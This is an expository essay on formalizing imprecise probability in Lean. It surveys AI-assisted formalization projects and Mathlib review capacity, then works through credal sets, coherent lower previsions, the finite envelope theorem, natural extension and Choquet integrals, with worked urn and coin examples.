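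Most mathematical topics can be formalized in several ways, though, and Mathlib already covers many such topics. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) say in *Growing Mathlib* that the possible designs often differ greatly in how easy they are to use, which is one reason people review contributions even though Lean checks the proofs. Where a textbook and Mathlib define something differently, a lemma can connect the two. For instance, Shum (2026) proves in *From Lecture Notes to Lean* that a textbook's Lebesgue integral for nonnegative functions agrees with Mathlib's, and can then use Mathlib's theorems about it. The envelope theorem would connect credal sets with lower previsions in the same way. If arguments over definitions had held up the work, there should be competing attempts or at least a dispute on a forum, but neither has turned up, probably because nobody got far enough to disagree.

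### What formalization costs now

Until recently, the effort required to formalize a general theory could by itself have explained why the libraries lack one. The proofs for seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, took more than 20 person-years. Few people would spend even a small fraction of that time on a theory with no immediate application.

AI systems have since made formal proofs much easier to write. In *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem* (January 2026), Freer announced a Lean project written with extensive help from Claude and GPT models. The theorem is that any infinite sequence of observations whose joint probabilities don't depend on their order behaves as if somebody had picked a distribution at random and then sampled from it independently. Freer formalized three proofs and had to fill significant gaps in Mathlib for each. The published paper, *Three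 Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4* (2026), explains that all three had to reach the same intermediate result before a shared ending, which gave a check on the AI-assisted work.

In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) has an AI agent formalize whole research papers in economics and computation. For each paper, the agent also produces a short file of definitions and theorem statements that a person can compare with the original without reading the proofs. The largest project so far is Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. Buzzard, who had led a community effort to formalize the same theorem since 2024, compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool on it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In a smaller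 experiment, Anthropic's researchers used agents on ordinary subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes.

| Project | Subject | Lines of formal code | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, as reported by Barrett and colleagues | Operating system kernel | About 480,000 | Over 20 person-years |
| Freer | De Finetti's theorem, three proofs | About 43,500 | Under three months |
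| Garg | 20 complete papers, 4 partial ones and a shared library | 986,391 | About a week's quota of a $200-a-month AI plan per paper |
| Anthropic | Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days and about six billion output tokens |
| Anthropic | Vinogradov's theorem | Not stated | Three days on three personal AI plans |

Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains because, as Paulson remarks, AI proofs tend to be messy and too detailed. Garg's figure comes to about $50 a paper but doesn't include anybody's time. In Shum's project, which covers a fourteen-chapter probability textbook with 81 definitions and 127 theorems, an AI agent drafts the Lean code, but people still spend time checking by hand that each statement means what the book means. The project is unfinished, and Shum gives no total cost. It has already turned up a theorem in the book that is false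 as stated because it omits a hypothesis assumed elsewhere.

The finite theory of credal sets is much smaller than any of these projects, so the effort required no longer explains why nobody has written it. AI may also make the existing scattered pieces easier to reuse, since Paulson finds that it can easily translate well-structured proofs from one proof assistant to another. But Garg dates the ability of AI models to formalize nontrivial research to early 2026, less than a year ago, so the theory may be missing partly because people haven't had time to write it.

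### The queue for review

Making proofs easier to produce does not help the people who review contributions to Mathlib, and may make their job harder. Baanen and colleagues counted around 30 maintainers in 2025, most of whom also had teaching, administrative or supervision duties, and about 1,500 open pull requests (proposed changes not yet merged or closed). The Lean community's guide puts the number of open pull requests at just under 2,000 for September 2025. Rothgang's *Growing mathlib* reports 650 contributors and 53 reviewers, 26 of whom are maintainers, who can accept code. Even standard results can take a while to get in. Marion (*Formalization paper on probability theory*, 2025) formalized the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in 2024, and the last piece reached Mathlib in March 2025.

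It is harder to establish how the queue has changed since then. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman describes an upward trend but couldn't find statistics that track it. The abstract of *MathlibPR*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can help with reviewing, calls human review the bottleneck on Mathlib's growth.

Mathlib allows AI-written code, but the Lean community asks contributors to disclose which tools they used and how, and to understand and vouch for everything they submit. The community also warns in its guide that, as of March 2026, AI-written code falls far short of Mathlib's standards for generality, maintainability and fit with the rest of the library, and that meeting them takes people who can write Lean by hand. After finishing the de Finetti project, Freer began discussing improvements with Mathlib's probability maintainers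 before trying to add any of it to the library. An AI-written theory of credal sets would need the same rewriting, and its contributor would also have to find a reviewer who knew the subject.

Scarce review time could keep a general theory of imprecise probability out of Mathlib for years, but it doesn't explain why nobody has published one elsewhere. Anyone can build on Mathlib in a separate repository without approval, and the guide recommends this for subjects outside the maintainers' expertise, citing combinatorial game theory as an example.

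### Who would ask for it

Several newer libraries don't depend on Mathlib's reviewers. StatLib, for mathematical statistics, launched in June 2026 and Tau Ceti in July, according to the language's history kept by the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. AI systems write and review all of Tau Ceti's mathematics, while people write the roadmaps that determine what goes in, as Reservoir's *Tau Ceti* explains. The library aims to cover roughly what graduate students at a specialist conference would know, which would include credal sets and the envelope theorem. The organizers won't submit anything to Mathlib themselves, but Mathlib's contributors are free to adapt the library's work.

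Even this arrangement needs someone who knows the subject, and Tau Ceti's organizers expect to need deep expertise in every area. Nobody appears to have counted the people who work on both imprecise probability and formal proof, so the evidence that they are few is indirect. When Freer announced the de Finetti project, Peter Pfaffelhuber replied that mathematical statistics was clearly missing from Mathlib, although many of its foundations were there. If a field as large as statistics had found so few people to formalize it by 2026, a small neighboring specialty has presumably found fewer. Garg wrote 14 of the 20 complete papers on his own list, which also suggests that people formalize what they know and care about. AI has lowered the skill required, since an expert in imprecise probability no longer has to write Lean proofs. But someone still has to read the formal definitions and judge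 whether they are right, and Garg says that too few contributors can do this.

Demand still matters too. Anthropic's agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem on Prove2Me, an open platform. According to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, the platform has 186 projects in number theory, algebraic topology, combinatorics and other fields, but somebody has to want a result enough to propose it. Garg's shared library depends on demand more directly. The AI agent moves a definition there from a paper's own folder when it judges that other papers are likely to use it, so a definition of credal sets could stay in one paper's folder until a second paper looked likely to need it. Garg's four unfinished papers also show that making proofs easier to produce doesn't by itself supply the foundations. Two of them need results on computational complexity, one needs Poisson processes and stopping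 times, and one needs a convergence theory for a random optimization method. Garg could not find this material in other libraries.

As of late 2026, the gap most likely exists because hardly anyone both understands the theory and wants a formal theorem that depends on it. Someone who sets out to check an infra-Bayesian result is one of those few, and could write the definitions in their own repository, as the DeepMind team did for debate.

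## Choosing a definition and proving the finite theory

Someone who starts a repository for imprecise probability first has to decide what kind of object will represent a belief. The literature has four candidates: a credal set, a coherent lower prevision, a set of desirable gambles, and a table of lower probabilities for events. With finitely many states, credal sets, coherent lower previsions and closed sets of desirable gambles can represent the same beliefs, so choosing among them is a matter of convenience. A table of lower probabilities can represent only some of those beliefs.

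### Prices and acceptable gambles

A lower prevision *L* gives the highest price *L*(*f*) that a person would pay for each gamble *f*. Miranda lists three axioms for a lower prevision that prices every gamble:

- Accepting sure gains: *L*(*f*) is at least the smallest payoff of *f*.
- Positive homogeneity: *L*(*λf*) = *λL*(*f*) for every positive number *λ*.
- Superlinearity: *L*(*f* + *g*) is at least *L*(*f*) + *L*(*g*).

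A lower prevision that satisfies all three axioms is *coherent*. Superlinearity is an inequality rather than an equality because two gambles can hedge each other, as the 3-6-0 gamble and its mirror image do. An ordinary expectation also satisfies the axioms, and the two sides of its superlinearity inequality are always equal.

The definition is short in Lean:

```lean
structure LowerPrevision (Ω : Type*) where
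  toFun : (Ω → ℝ) → ℝ
  sure_gain : ∀ (f : Ω → ℝ) (a : ℝ), (∀ ω, a ≤ f ω) → a ≤ toFun f
  pos_homog : ∀ (f : Ω → ℝ) (c : ℝ), 0 < c → toFun (c • f) = c * toFun f
  superlinear : ∀ f g : Ω → ℝ, toFun f + toFun g ≤ toFun (f + g)
```

Here `Ω → ℝ` is the type of functions from states to real numbers. With finitely many states, every such function is bounded, so it is a gamble. By the sure-gain line, if no payoff of *f* is below *a*, then the price of *f* is at least *a*. This form avoids mentioning a smallest payoff.

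A *set of desirable gambles* describes the same person by the gambles they would accept with no price attached. Authors differ on the axioms. In the version that Miranda matches with lower previsions, the set includes every gamble that gains money in every state and excludes every gamble that loses money in every state. It also includes all sums and positive multiples of its members, and it includes *f* whenever it includes *f* + *δ* for every positive number *δ*. The set is therefore a closed convex cone.

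Converting between the two descriptions is easy. A gamble *f* is acceptable when *L*(*f*) is at least 0, and *L*(*f*) is the largest number *μ* for which *f* − *μ* is acceptable. On Ellsberg's urn, a gamble that pays *r* on red, *b* on black and *y* on yellow has a lower expectation of (*r* + 2 min(*b*, *y*))/3, so it is acceptable when *r* + 2 min(*b*, *y*) is at least 0. Buying the 3-6-0 gamble for 1 leaves net payoffs of 2, 5 and −1, which is just acceptable because 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Buying it for 2 leaves 1, 4 and −2, which is not acceptable because 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3.

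### What event bounds leave out

Lower probabilities of events don't determine lower expectations, as the urn with equal numbers of red and black balls showed, so they are a poor starting point for the imprecise theory.

For another example, suppose a player knows only that an urn of red, black and yellow balls has at least as many yellow balls as red ones. A gamble pays 0 on red, 1 on black and 2 on yellow. If the three probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, its expected value is

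$$p_2 + 2p_3 = 1 + (p_3 - p_1) \ge 1,$$

because the probabilities add up to 1 and *p*₃ is at least *p*₁. An urn with only black balls reaches the bound, so the lower expectation is 1.

Now suppose someone records only the lower probability of each event. Each colour has lower probability 0, and so do "red or black" and "red or yellow". "Black or yellow" has lower probability 1/2, since at most half the balls can be red. An urn that is half red and half black satisfies all these bounds and gives the gamble an expected value of 1/2, the lowest they allow. The event bounds therefore guarantee less than the player's full knowledge, which guarantees an expected value of 1.

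Quaeghebeur draws distributions over three outcomes as points in a triangle, which makes the loss easy to see. A bound on the probability of an event cuts the triangle along a line parallel to one of its sides. The constraint "at least as many yellow as red" cuts it along a line through a corner, which no collection of such bounds can reproduce.

The event table is also compatible with every value in between. Suppose the player knows that red makes up at most half the balls and that its share exceeds yellow's by at most *c*. For any *c* from 0 to 1/2, the table is the same and the gamble's lower expectation is 1 − *c*. Miranda points out that a coherent lower probability usually has infinitely many coherent extensions to gambles. The difference can change decisions. An agent that follows the maximin rule and must choose between this gamble and a sure 0.75 takes the gamble if it has the credal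 set, but the sure payment if it has only the event table and assumes the worst.

improb has separate classes for the two kinds of object. Its class for lower probabilities raises an error if a user tries to assign a value to a gamble that isn't just a bet on an event, and a more general class accepts other gambles. A formal library should separate them too, since infra-Bayesian theorems are about expected payoffs.

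### Choosing for a proof assistant

Credal sets are the obvious choice for infra-Bayesian work because its hypotheses are already sets. Examples are easy to write down, and many results can be proved one distribution at a time.

Most of the work is in proving the side conditions. Whenever a construction produces a new set of distributions, the author has to show that the set is nonempty, closed and convex, and sometimes it isn't. For example, Quaeghebeur warns that the set of all independent products of distributions from two credal sets need not be convex, even if both credal sets are. Dropping the nonemptiness condition would be dangerous because Mathlib sets the infimum of an empty set of real numbers to 0, so an empty "credal set" would give a sure payoff of 5 a lower expectation of 0.

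Lower previsions need no topology, and proofs about them are mostly short algebra. Miranda observes that weighted averages, pointwise minima and pointwise limits of coherent lower previsions are coherent. To prove each of these in Lean, a user would only have to check the three axioms. But the axioms don't involve distributions, so someone would have to prove the envelope theorem before a proof could begin with "let *p* be the worst distribution in the set".

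Sets of desirable gambles fit well with Mathlib's theory of convex cones and make conditioning simple. To price a gamble given that the ball is black, one asks whether the person would accept a bet that is called off if the ball isn't black. Such a bet on black at price *μ* pays 1 − *μ* if the ball is black and 0 if it is red or yellow. On Ellsberg's urn this is acceptable for every *μ* up to 1, so the lower probability of black given black is correctly 1. Defining conditional probability by division gave 0 in Lean.

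Quaeghebeur describes four versions of the axioms for desirable gambles, which differ over gambles on the boundary of the cone. Suppose a player is certain that an urn has no black balls, and consider a gamble that loses 1 on black and pays nothing otherwise. Its lower expectation is 0, so it is desirable under the closed version. A stricter version excludes it because it can lose and can never win. According to Miranda, the stricter sets help with conditioning on events of probability zero. They also contain information that a lower prevision leaves out, so converting to a lower prevision and back may not return the original set. Walley's criticisms of credal sets led him to argue for desirable gambles instead. *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles* (2026) proposes a way to avoid some of those criticisms while still working with sets of probabilities. It represents a belief by a collection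 of constraints on probabilities that is closed under finite intersections.

The best plan for checking infra-Bayesian results is probably to define both credal sets and coherent lower previsions, and to prove the envelope theorem early. Formalizers could then state hypotheses as credal sets and do algebra with lower previsions. The theorem's proof already uses the cone of acceptable gambles, so a definition of desirable gambles can wait until someone needs the stricter versions.

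### The finite envelope theorem

By the finite envelope theorem, a functional *L* on the gambles over a finite, nonempty set of states is a coherent lower prevision if and only if it is the lower expectation of some credal set, and that credal set is unique.

The proof that a lower expectation satisfies the axioms is short. An average of payoffs is never below the smallest payoff, and multiplying a gamble by *λ* multiplies all its expected values by *λ*. Superlinearity follows from the linearity of each ordinary expectation.

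To prove the other direction, we must construct distributions from prices alone. We first show that *L*(*a*) = *a* for every constant *a*. Homogeneity gives *L*(0) = 2*L*(0), so *L*(0) = 0. The sure-gain axiom gives *L*(*a*) ≥ *a* and *L*(−*a*) ≥ −*a*. By superlinearity, *L*(*a*) + *L*(−*a*) ≤ *L*(0) = 0, so *L*(*a*) ≤ −*L*(−*a*) ≤ *a*.

The next consequence is constant additivity:

$$L(f + a) = L(f) + a.$$

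Superlinearity gives *L*(*f* + *a*) ≥ *L*(*f*) + *a*. Applying it again to *f* + *a* and −*a* gives *L*(*f*) ≥ *L*(*f* + *a*) − *a*, so *L*(*f* + *a*) = *L*(*f*) + *a*. *L* is also monotone, because if *f* is at least *g* in every state, then *L*(*f*) ≥ *L*(*g*) + *L*(*f* − *g*) ≥ *L*(*g*). Therefore, if two gambles differ by at most *ε* in every state, their prices also differ by at most *ε*, so *L* is continuous.

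Let *K* be the set of gambles *g* with *L*(*g*) ≥ 0. By the axioms, *K* contains all sums and positive multiples of its members, along with every gamble that never loses money. It is a closed set because *L* is continuous. Now let *C* be the set of distributions that give every gamble in *K* a nonnegative expected value:

$$C = \Big\{\, p \;:\; \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, g(\omega) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } g \in K \Big\}.$$

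Every distribution in *C* gives *f* an expected value of at least *L*(*f*). By constant additivity, *L*(*f* − *L*(*f*)) = *L*(*f*) − *L*(*f*) = 0, so the gamble *f* − *L*(*f*) belongs to *K*. Every distribution in *C* therefore gives this gamble a nonnegative expected value.

It remains to find distributions in *C* that come as close to *L*(*f*) as one likes. Take any number *a* greater than *L*(*f*). The gamble *f* − *a* has price *L*(*f*) − *a*, which is negative, so it lies outside *K*. Since *K* is closed and convex, a hyperplane separates it from *f* − *a*. In other words, there are a vector *q* and a number *c* with

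$$\sum_\omega q(\omega)\,(f(\omega) - a) \;<\; c \;\le\; \sum_\omega q(\omega)\, g(\omega) \quad \text{for every } g \in K.$$

The zero gamble is in *K*, so *c* is at most 0. If the sum on the right were negative for some *g* in *K*, then a large enough multiple of *g*, which is also in *K*, would make it less than *c*. So the sum on the left is negative, and the sum on the right is at least 0 for every *g* in *K*.

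Each entry of the vector *q* is nonnegative because, for each state, *K* contains the gamble that pays 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The entries can't all be 0, because the sum on the left is negative. Dividing *q* by the total of its entries therefore gives a distribution *p* in *C* under which the expected value of *f* is less than *a*.

Because *a* could be any number above *L*(*f*), the infimum of the expected values of *f* over *C* is *L*(*f*). The argument also shows that *C* isn't empty. *C* is closed and convex because each gamble in *K* contributes one linear inequality. With finitely many states, a closed set of distributions is compact, so some distribution in *C* attains this infimum.

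On Ellsberg's urn, let *f* be the 3-6-0 gamble, whose price is 1, and let *a* = 2. Then *f* − *a* pays 1 on red, 4 on black and −2 on yellow. The vector *q* = (1, 0, 2) separates *f* − *a* from *K*. Its dot product with *f* − *a* is 1 − 4 = −3. Its dot product with a gamble in *K* that pays *r*, *b* and *y* is *r* + 2*y*, which is at least *r* + 2 min(*b*, *y*) and therefore nonnegative. Dividing *q* by 3 gives (1/3, 0, 2/3), the distribution for the urn with no black balls, under which the expected value of *f* equals its price of 1.

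The proof of uniqueness also uses separation. Suppose another credal set *D* has the same lower expectation. Each distribution in *D* gives every gamble in *K* a nonnegative expected value, so *D* is contained in *C*. If some *p* in *C* were missing from *D*, a hyperplane would separate *p* from *D*. That hyperplane defines a gamble whose expected value under *p* is below its lower expectation over *D*, which is impossible for a member of *C*. This step fails if *D* isn't closed and convex. For instance, the 61 possible compositions of Ellsberg's urn have the same lower expectation as the line segment that contains them.

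### A proof that already exists in Lean

Most of this theorem is already in MathFin, a Lean library of about 158,000 lines. Coelho (2026), in *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4*, describes the library as a whole. The relevant theorem, `coherentRisk_isLUB`, comes from finance, where a *risk measure* assigns a number to each possible loss. The risk measure is *coherent* if it satisfies four conditions:

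- A larger loss never has a smaller risk.
- Adding a sure loss of *a* adds *a* to the risk.
- Multiplying a loss by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number.
- The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their risks.

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath showed in 1999 that every coherent risk measure on a finite set of states is a worst-case expected loss. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) explains the formal proof, which is the argument above with the signs reversed. A loss is acceptable if its risk is at most 0, and the acceptable losses form a closed convex cone. If a loss *Z* has risk greater than *b*, then *Z* − *b* lies outside the cone. Separating *Z* − *b* from the cone and normalizing the result gives a distribution under which every acceptable loss has expected value at most 0 and *Z* has expected value greater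 than *b*.

The formal proof needs some details that a textbook would skip. Mathlib's separation theorem gives a linear functional instead of a list of coefficients, so one of Coelho's lemmas recovers the coefficients from the functional's values on the individual states. Another lemma, used for the step with large multiples, states that a linear functional with a lower bound on a cone is nonnegative there. Coelho also uses both lemmas to prove that a finite market without arbitrage has a probability distribution under which every asset's price is fair.

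Coelho states that the risk of *Z* is the least upper bound of *Z*'s expected values over the representing set of distributions. This is better than using Lean's supremum function, which returns 0 for an empty set of real numbers. An empty set has no least upper bound in the real numbers, so Coelho's theorem also guarantees that the representing set is nonempty.

### Losses, positions and payoffs

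Anyone who reuses the theorem has to be careful with signs. MathFin's risk measures take losses, but other authors apply risk measures to *positions*, where a larger number is better. Lower previsions also take payoffs, but a higher lower prevision is better, whereas a higher risk is worse. The table shows the 3-6-0 gamble *f* on Ellsberg's urn in each convention.

| | Risk of a loss (MathFin) | Risk of a position | Lower prevision |
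|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −*f* | *f* | *f* |
| Input on red, black, yellow | −3, −6, 0 | 3, 6, 0 | 3, 6, 0 |
| Formula | Largest expected loss | Largest expected value of −*f* | Smallest expected value of *f* |
| Value | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Value after adding a sure payoff of 2 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Acceptable if the value is | At most 0 | At most 0 | At least 0 |
| Value of a sum | At most the sum of the values | At most the sum of the values | At least the sum of the values |

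If *ρ* is MathFin's risk of a loss, the corresponding lower prevision is

$$L(f) = -\rho(-f).$$

Both minus signs matter. Without the inner one, the 3-6-0 gamble would get −*ρ*(*f*) = −5, which is the lower expectation of −*f*. Without the outer one, it would get −1. With neither, it would get *ρ*(*f*) = 5, its upper expectation. Lean would accept any of these as a definition, so proving that the urn example gives 1 would be a useful test. MathFin already contains part of the conversion. According to the library's documentation, *formal-mathfin*, a lemma there translates coherence from positions to losses, and Coelho uses this lemma when checking the theorem against a separate statement.

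To get the envelope theorem from MathFin, a user would start with a coherent lower prevision *L* and define *ρ*(*Z*) as −*L*(−*Z*). Two of the four conditions on *ρ* follow from the homogeneity and superlinearity of *L* by changing signs, and the other two follow from the monotonicity and constant additivity of *L* proved above. Coelho's theorem then applies, and its representing set is exactly *C*. The theorem also takes a finite measure on the states as a parameter. A user with no particular measure in mind can supply the counting measure, which gives every state weight 1, so no state is left out.

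The user would still have to write short proofs that every lower expectation is coherent, that some distribution reaches the minimum, and that the credal set is unique. Each MathFin release fixes particular versions of Lean and Mathlib, so it may be easier to copy the few definitions and lemmas needed, which the Apache 2.0 licence permits, than to import the whole library. Coelho proves the representation only for finite state spaces, so a project about infinite histories will eventually need a different proof.

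### What Walley's theory adds

MathFin's theorem assumes that the risk measure assigns a value to every loss. Walley's theory also covers people who have assigned values to only a few gambles. An infra-Bayesian project can postpone formalizing this partial case, because its hypotheses are given as complete sets of distributions, but anyone who starts from expert judgements or a table of event probabilities will need it.

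A set of prices *avoids sure loss* if no combination of the bets it commits a person to loses money in every state. Miranda illustrates this with a game-show contestant who will draw a green, red or black ball. In thousands of euros, prize A pays 10, 5 and 0 on the three colours, and prize B pays 0, 5 and 9. If the contestant pays 5 for A and 5.5 for B, the total cost is 10.5, but the two prizes together never pay more than 10, so these prices do not avoid sure loss.

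Coherence is stricter. Suppose the contestant would pay up to 5 for A and up to 4 for B, but wouldn't sell B for less than 6. No combination of these bets loses for certain. But buying A for 5 nets 5, 0 and −5, while selling B for 5 would net 5, 0 and −4, which is at least as good for every colour. Someone willing to buy A for 5 should therefore be willing to sell B for 5. On a restricted set of gambles, coherence means that no stated price can be improved in this way by combining the others. When the set is closed under addition and multiplication by any real number, this condition simplifies to the three axioms above.

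The *natural extension* finds what a person's stated prices imply about other gambles. If the person has priced gambles *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ at *P*(*g*₁), …, *P*(*g*ₙ), the implied price of *f* is

$$E(f) = \sup_{\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n \ge 0} \; \min_{\omega} \Big( f(\omega) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \big( g_i(\omega) - P(g_i) \big) \Big).$$

Each *λᵢ* is a quantity of *g*ᵢ bought at its stated price. If *f* − *μ* pays at least as much in every state as some package of purchases the person already accepts, the person should also pay *μ* for *f*. With finitely many states and stated prices, finding the largest such *μ* is a linear program.

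If the host now offers prize C, which pays 2, 3 and 4, its natural extension is 2.8 at prices of 5 for A and 4 for B. The package is a fifth of a unit of B, which nets −0.8, 0.2 and 1. Adding 2.8 gives 2, 3 and 3.8, which is never more than C pays. The distribution with probability 0.2 for green and 0.8 for red shows that the prices imply nothing higher. Under it, A is worth 6 and B is worth 4, so it is consistent with both prices, and C is worth exactly 2.8. A proof assistant can check the package and the distribution by arithmetic, so an ordinary linear programming solver could find them without anyone having to trust the solver.

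For the urn with at least as many yellow balls as red ones, the event table priced "black or yellow" at 1/2. Buying one unit of that bet at 1/2 nets −1/2 on red and 1/2 on the other colours. Adding 1/2 gives 0, 1 and 1, which never exceeds the gamble's payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. So the 1/2 found earlier is the natural extension of the event table.

In general, if the stated prices avoid sure loss, the natural extension of *f* equals its smallest expected value over the distributions consistent with those prices. The envelope theorem makes this fairly easy to prove. Avoiding sure loss keeps *E*(*f*) finite. Setting every *λᵢ* to 0 shows that *E* accepts sure gains. Scaling the purchases gives homogeneity, and combining two packages gives superlinearity. *E* is therefore a coherent lower prevision, and the envelope theorem supplies its credal set. Every distribution in that set is consistent with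 the stated prices, since *E*(*gᵢ*) is at least *P*(*gᵢ*). Conversely, under any distribution consistent with the stated prices, every package has a nonnegative expected value, so the expected value of *f* is at least *E*(*f*).

Coelho ran into a related problem with *superhedging*, finding the cheapest portfolio that covers a payment in every state. MathFin has a proof that this cost is at least the payment's expected value under any distribution that prices the market's assets fairly, but no proof that it equals the largest such expected value. Coelho explains that the usual argument needs the cone of payments that a portfolio can cover to be closed, and that MathFin's version of Mathlib lacks the general result that finitely generated cones are closed. The argument for natural extension doesn't need this result, because the gambles with *E*(*f*) ≥ 0 form a closed set by continuity alone.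 The same approach should give the missing equality for superhedging, though showing that some particular package achieves the supremum would still require the result about cones.

*Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) describes another possible starting point, a Lean module of about 200 lines that proves Stiemke's theorem for any finite set of states. By that theorem, either some portfolio never loses and sometimes gains, or there are strictly positive weights under which every asset's average net payoff is 0. The module also has a version in which the weights form a probability distribution. It would need some adapting, because a portfolio can include negative amounts of an asset, whereas a stated buying price commits a person only to buying. The theorem's weights are also strictly positive, whereas a distribution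 consistent with a set of buying prices can give some states probability 0, as the one for prize C did.

Partial domains also require a decision about how to write a function defined for only some gambles. One way, modelled on Mathlib's treatment of matroids, is to let *P* be a function on all gambles, keep a separate set of the gambles that the person has priced, and ignore the values of *P* outside it. This works well with Quaeghebeur's definition of coherence, under which the stated prices are coherent if they avoid sure loss and the natural extension agrees with them on every gamble in the set.

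Some shortcuts that are safe for complete price lists fail on partial ones. One is to define a precise probability as a set of prices that is coherent both as buying prices and as selling prices. Miranda gives a counterexample in which four gambles on five states are each priced at 0. These prices pass both tests, but no distribution can give all four gambles an expected value of 0, because the first two together always pay exactly 1 less than the other two together.

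## Adding capacities and Choquet integrals

Event bounds are worth adding once the finite theory exists, although they can't replace credal sets. Many imprecise models come as a table of lower probabilities, and the Choquet integral computes a gamble's lower expectation directly from the table, without a search for the worst distribution. The result is correct only if the table meets a certain condition, so a library needs a theorem connecting the integral to lower expectations.

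### Integrating by level sets

Let *v* be a capacity, and let *f* be a gamble whose payoffs, in increasing order, are *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. The Choquet integral of *f* is

$$\int f\,dv = x_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} (x_i - x_{i-1})\, v(f \ge x_i).$$

The gamble pays at least *x*₁ for certain. The formula weights each further step up in payoff by the capacity of its *level set*, the event that the gamble pays at least the higher amount. If *v* is an ordinary probability, the formula gives the expected value.

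On Ellsberg's urn, the 3-6-0 gamble pays at least 3 on red or black, whose lower probability is 1/3, and 6 on black, whose lower probability is 0. Its Choquet integral is 0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 0 = 1, the same as its lower expectation.

For any credal set, the Choquet integral never exceeds the lower expectation. Each distribution in the set gives every level set at least its lower probability, so by the formula that distribution's expected value is at least the Choquet integral. The integral equals the lower expectation exactly when a single distribution gives all the relevant level sets their lower probabilities. In the urn example, the distribution with no black balls does this.

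Sorting payoffs is awkward in Lean, because a gamble with tied payoffs has several valid orders of states. An equivalent definition avoids it. If all the payoffs lie between *a* and *b*, the integral equals *a* plus the ordinary integral of *v*(*f* ≥ *r*) as *r* runs from *a* to *b*:

```lean
structure Capacity (Ω : Type*) where
  toFun : Set Ω → ℝ
  map_empty : toFun ∅ = 0
  map_univ : toFun Set.univ = 1
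  mono : ∀ A B : Set Ω, A ⊆ B → toFun A ≤ toFun B

noncomputable def Capacity.choquet {Ω : Type*} (v : Capacity Ω)
    (f : Ω → ℝ) (a b : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  a + ∫ r in a..b, v.toFun {ω | r ≤ f ω}
```

A first lemma would show that the choice of bounds doesn't matter, and a second would recover the finite sum. *Hierarchical Structure of Uncertainty* also defines the integral from the capacities of level sets and then proves the sum as a lemma.

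### Two coins in a box

A box holds two fair coins, one with faces 1 and 2 and the other with faces 3 and 4. Somebody picks a coin by an unknown method and tosses it. The credal set contains (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) and every mixture of the two. A gamble pays 2 on face 1, nothing on face 2, and 1 on face 3 or 4. Its expected payoff is 1 with either coin, so its lower expectation is 1.

The Choquet integral is only 1/2. The gamble pays at least 1 on faces 1, 3 and 4, which together have lower probability 1/2, reached when the first coin is certain to be picked. It pays 2 only on face 1, which has lower probability 0, reached when the second coin is certain to be picked. The integral adds these two lower probabilities, although no single way of picking the coin produces both.

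A capacity is *two-monotone* if, for all events *A* and *B*,

$$v(A \cup B) + v(A \cap B) \ge v(A) + v(B).$$

The coins violate this. Let *A* be "1 or 3" and *B* be "1 or 4". Each coin has exactly one face in each event, so both events have lower probability 1/2. Their union has lower probability 1/2 and their intersection has lower probability 0, so the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1.

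A library needs the theorem that relates a capacity's Choquet integral to its core, the set of probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the capacity does. With finitely many states, a capacity is two-monotone if and only if its core is nonempty and, for every gamble, its Choquet integral equals the lower expectation over the core.

One direction has a one-line proof. The sum of a bet on *A* and a bet on *B* pays at least 1 on *A* ∪ *B* and 2 on *A* ∩ *B*, so its Choquet integral is *v*(*A* ∪ *B*) + *v*(*A* ∩ *B*). If the integral is a lower expectation, it is superlinear, so this value is at least *v*(*A*) + *v*(*B*). The gamble on the coins is a sum of this kind.

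For the other direction, list the states from the highest payoff to the lowest, and let *S*ᵢ contain the first *i* of them. Give the *i*-th state the probability

$$p(\omega_i) = v(S_i) - v(S_{i-1}).$$

These numbers are nonnegative and add up to 1. Under *p* every level set has probability equal to its capacity, so the expected value of *f* is its Choquet integral. It remains to show that *p* is in the core. Take an event *A* whose last state in the list is *ω*ᵢ. The union of *A* and *S*ᵢ₋₁ is *S*ᵢ, and their intersection is *A* without *ω*ᵢ. Two-monotonicity then gives

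$$p(\omega_i) \ge v(A) - v(A \setminus \{\omega_i\}).$$

If we remove the states of *A* one at a time, from last to first, and add up these inequalities, we get *p*(*A*) ≥ *v*(*A*). For the two coins, the same construction puts probability 1/2 on face 2 and 1/2 on face 3. That distribution gives "1 or 4" probability 0, so it lies outside the core.

A credal set can also be smaller than the core of its own lower probability. For example, the credal set for an urn with at least as many yellow balls as red ones has a two-monotone lower probability, but the core also contains the distribution that gives red and black probability 1/2 each.

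| Model | Gamble | Two-monotone | Credal set is the whole core | Choquet integral | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's urn | 3, 6, 0 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Two coins | 2, 0, 1, 1 | No | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| At least as many yellow as red | 0, 1, 2 | Yes | No | 1/2 | 1 |

A formal theorem that replaces a lower expectation with a Choquet integral must therefore assume both conditions. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be arbitrary credal sets, so neither condition holds automatically.

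### Gambles that rank the states alike

If two gambles are comonotonic, a single ordering ranks the states from best to worst for both gambles and their sum. The recipe above then yields the same *p* for all three. Each Choquet integral is an ordinary expected value under *p*, so the integral is additive for these gambles. This holds for any capacity, because the argument does not require two-monotonicity.

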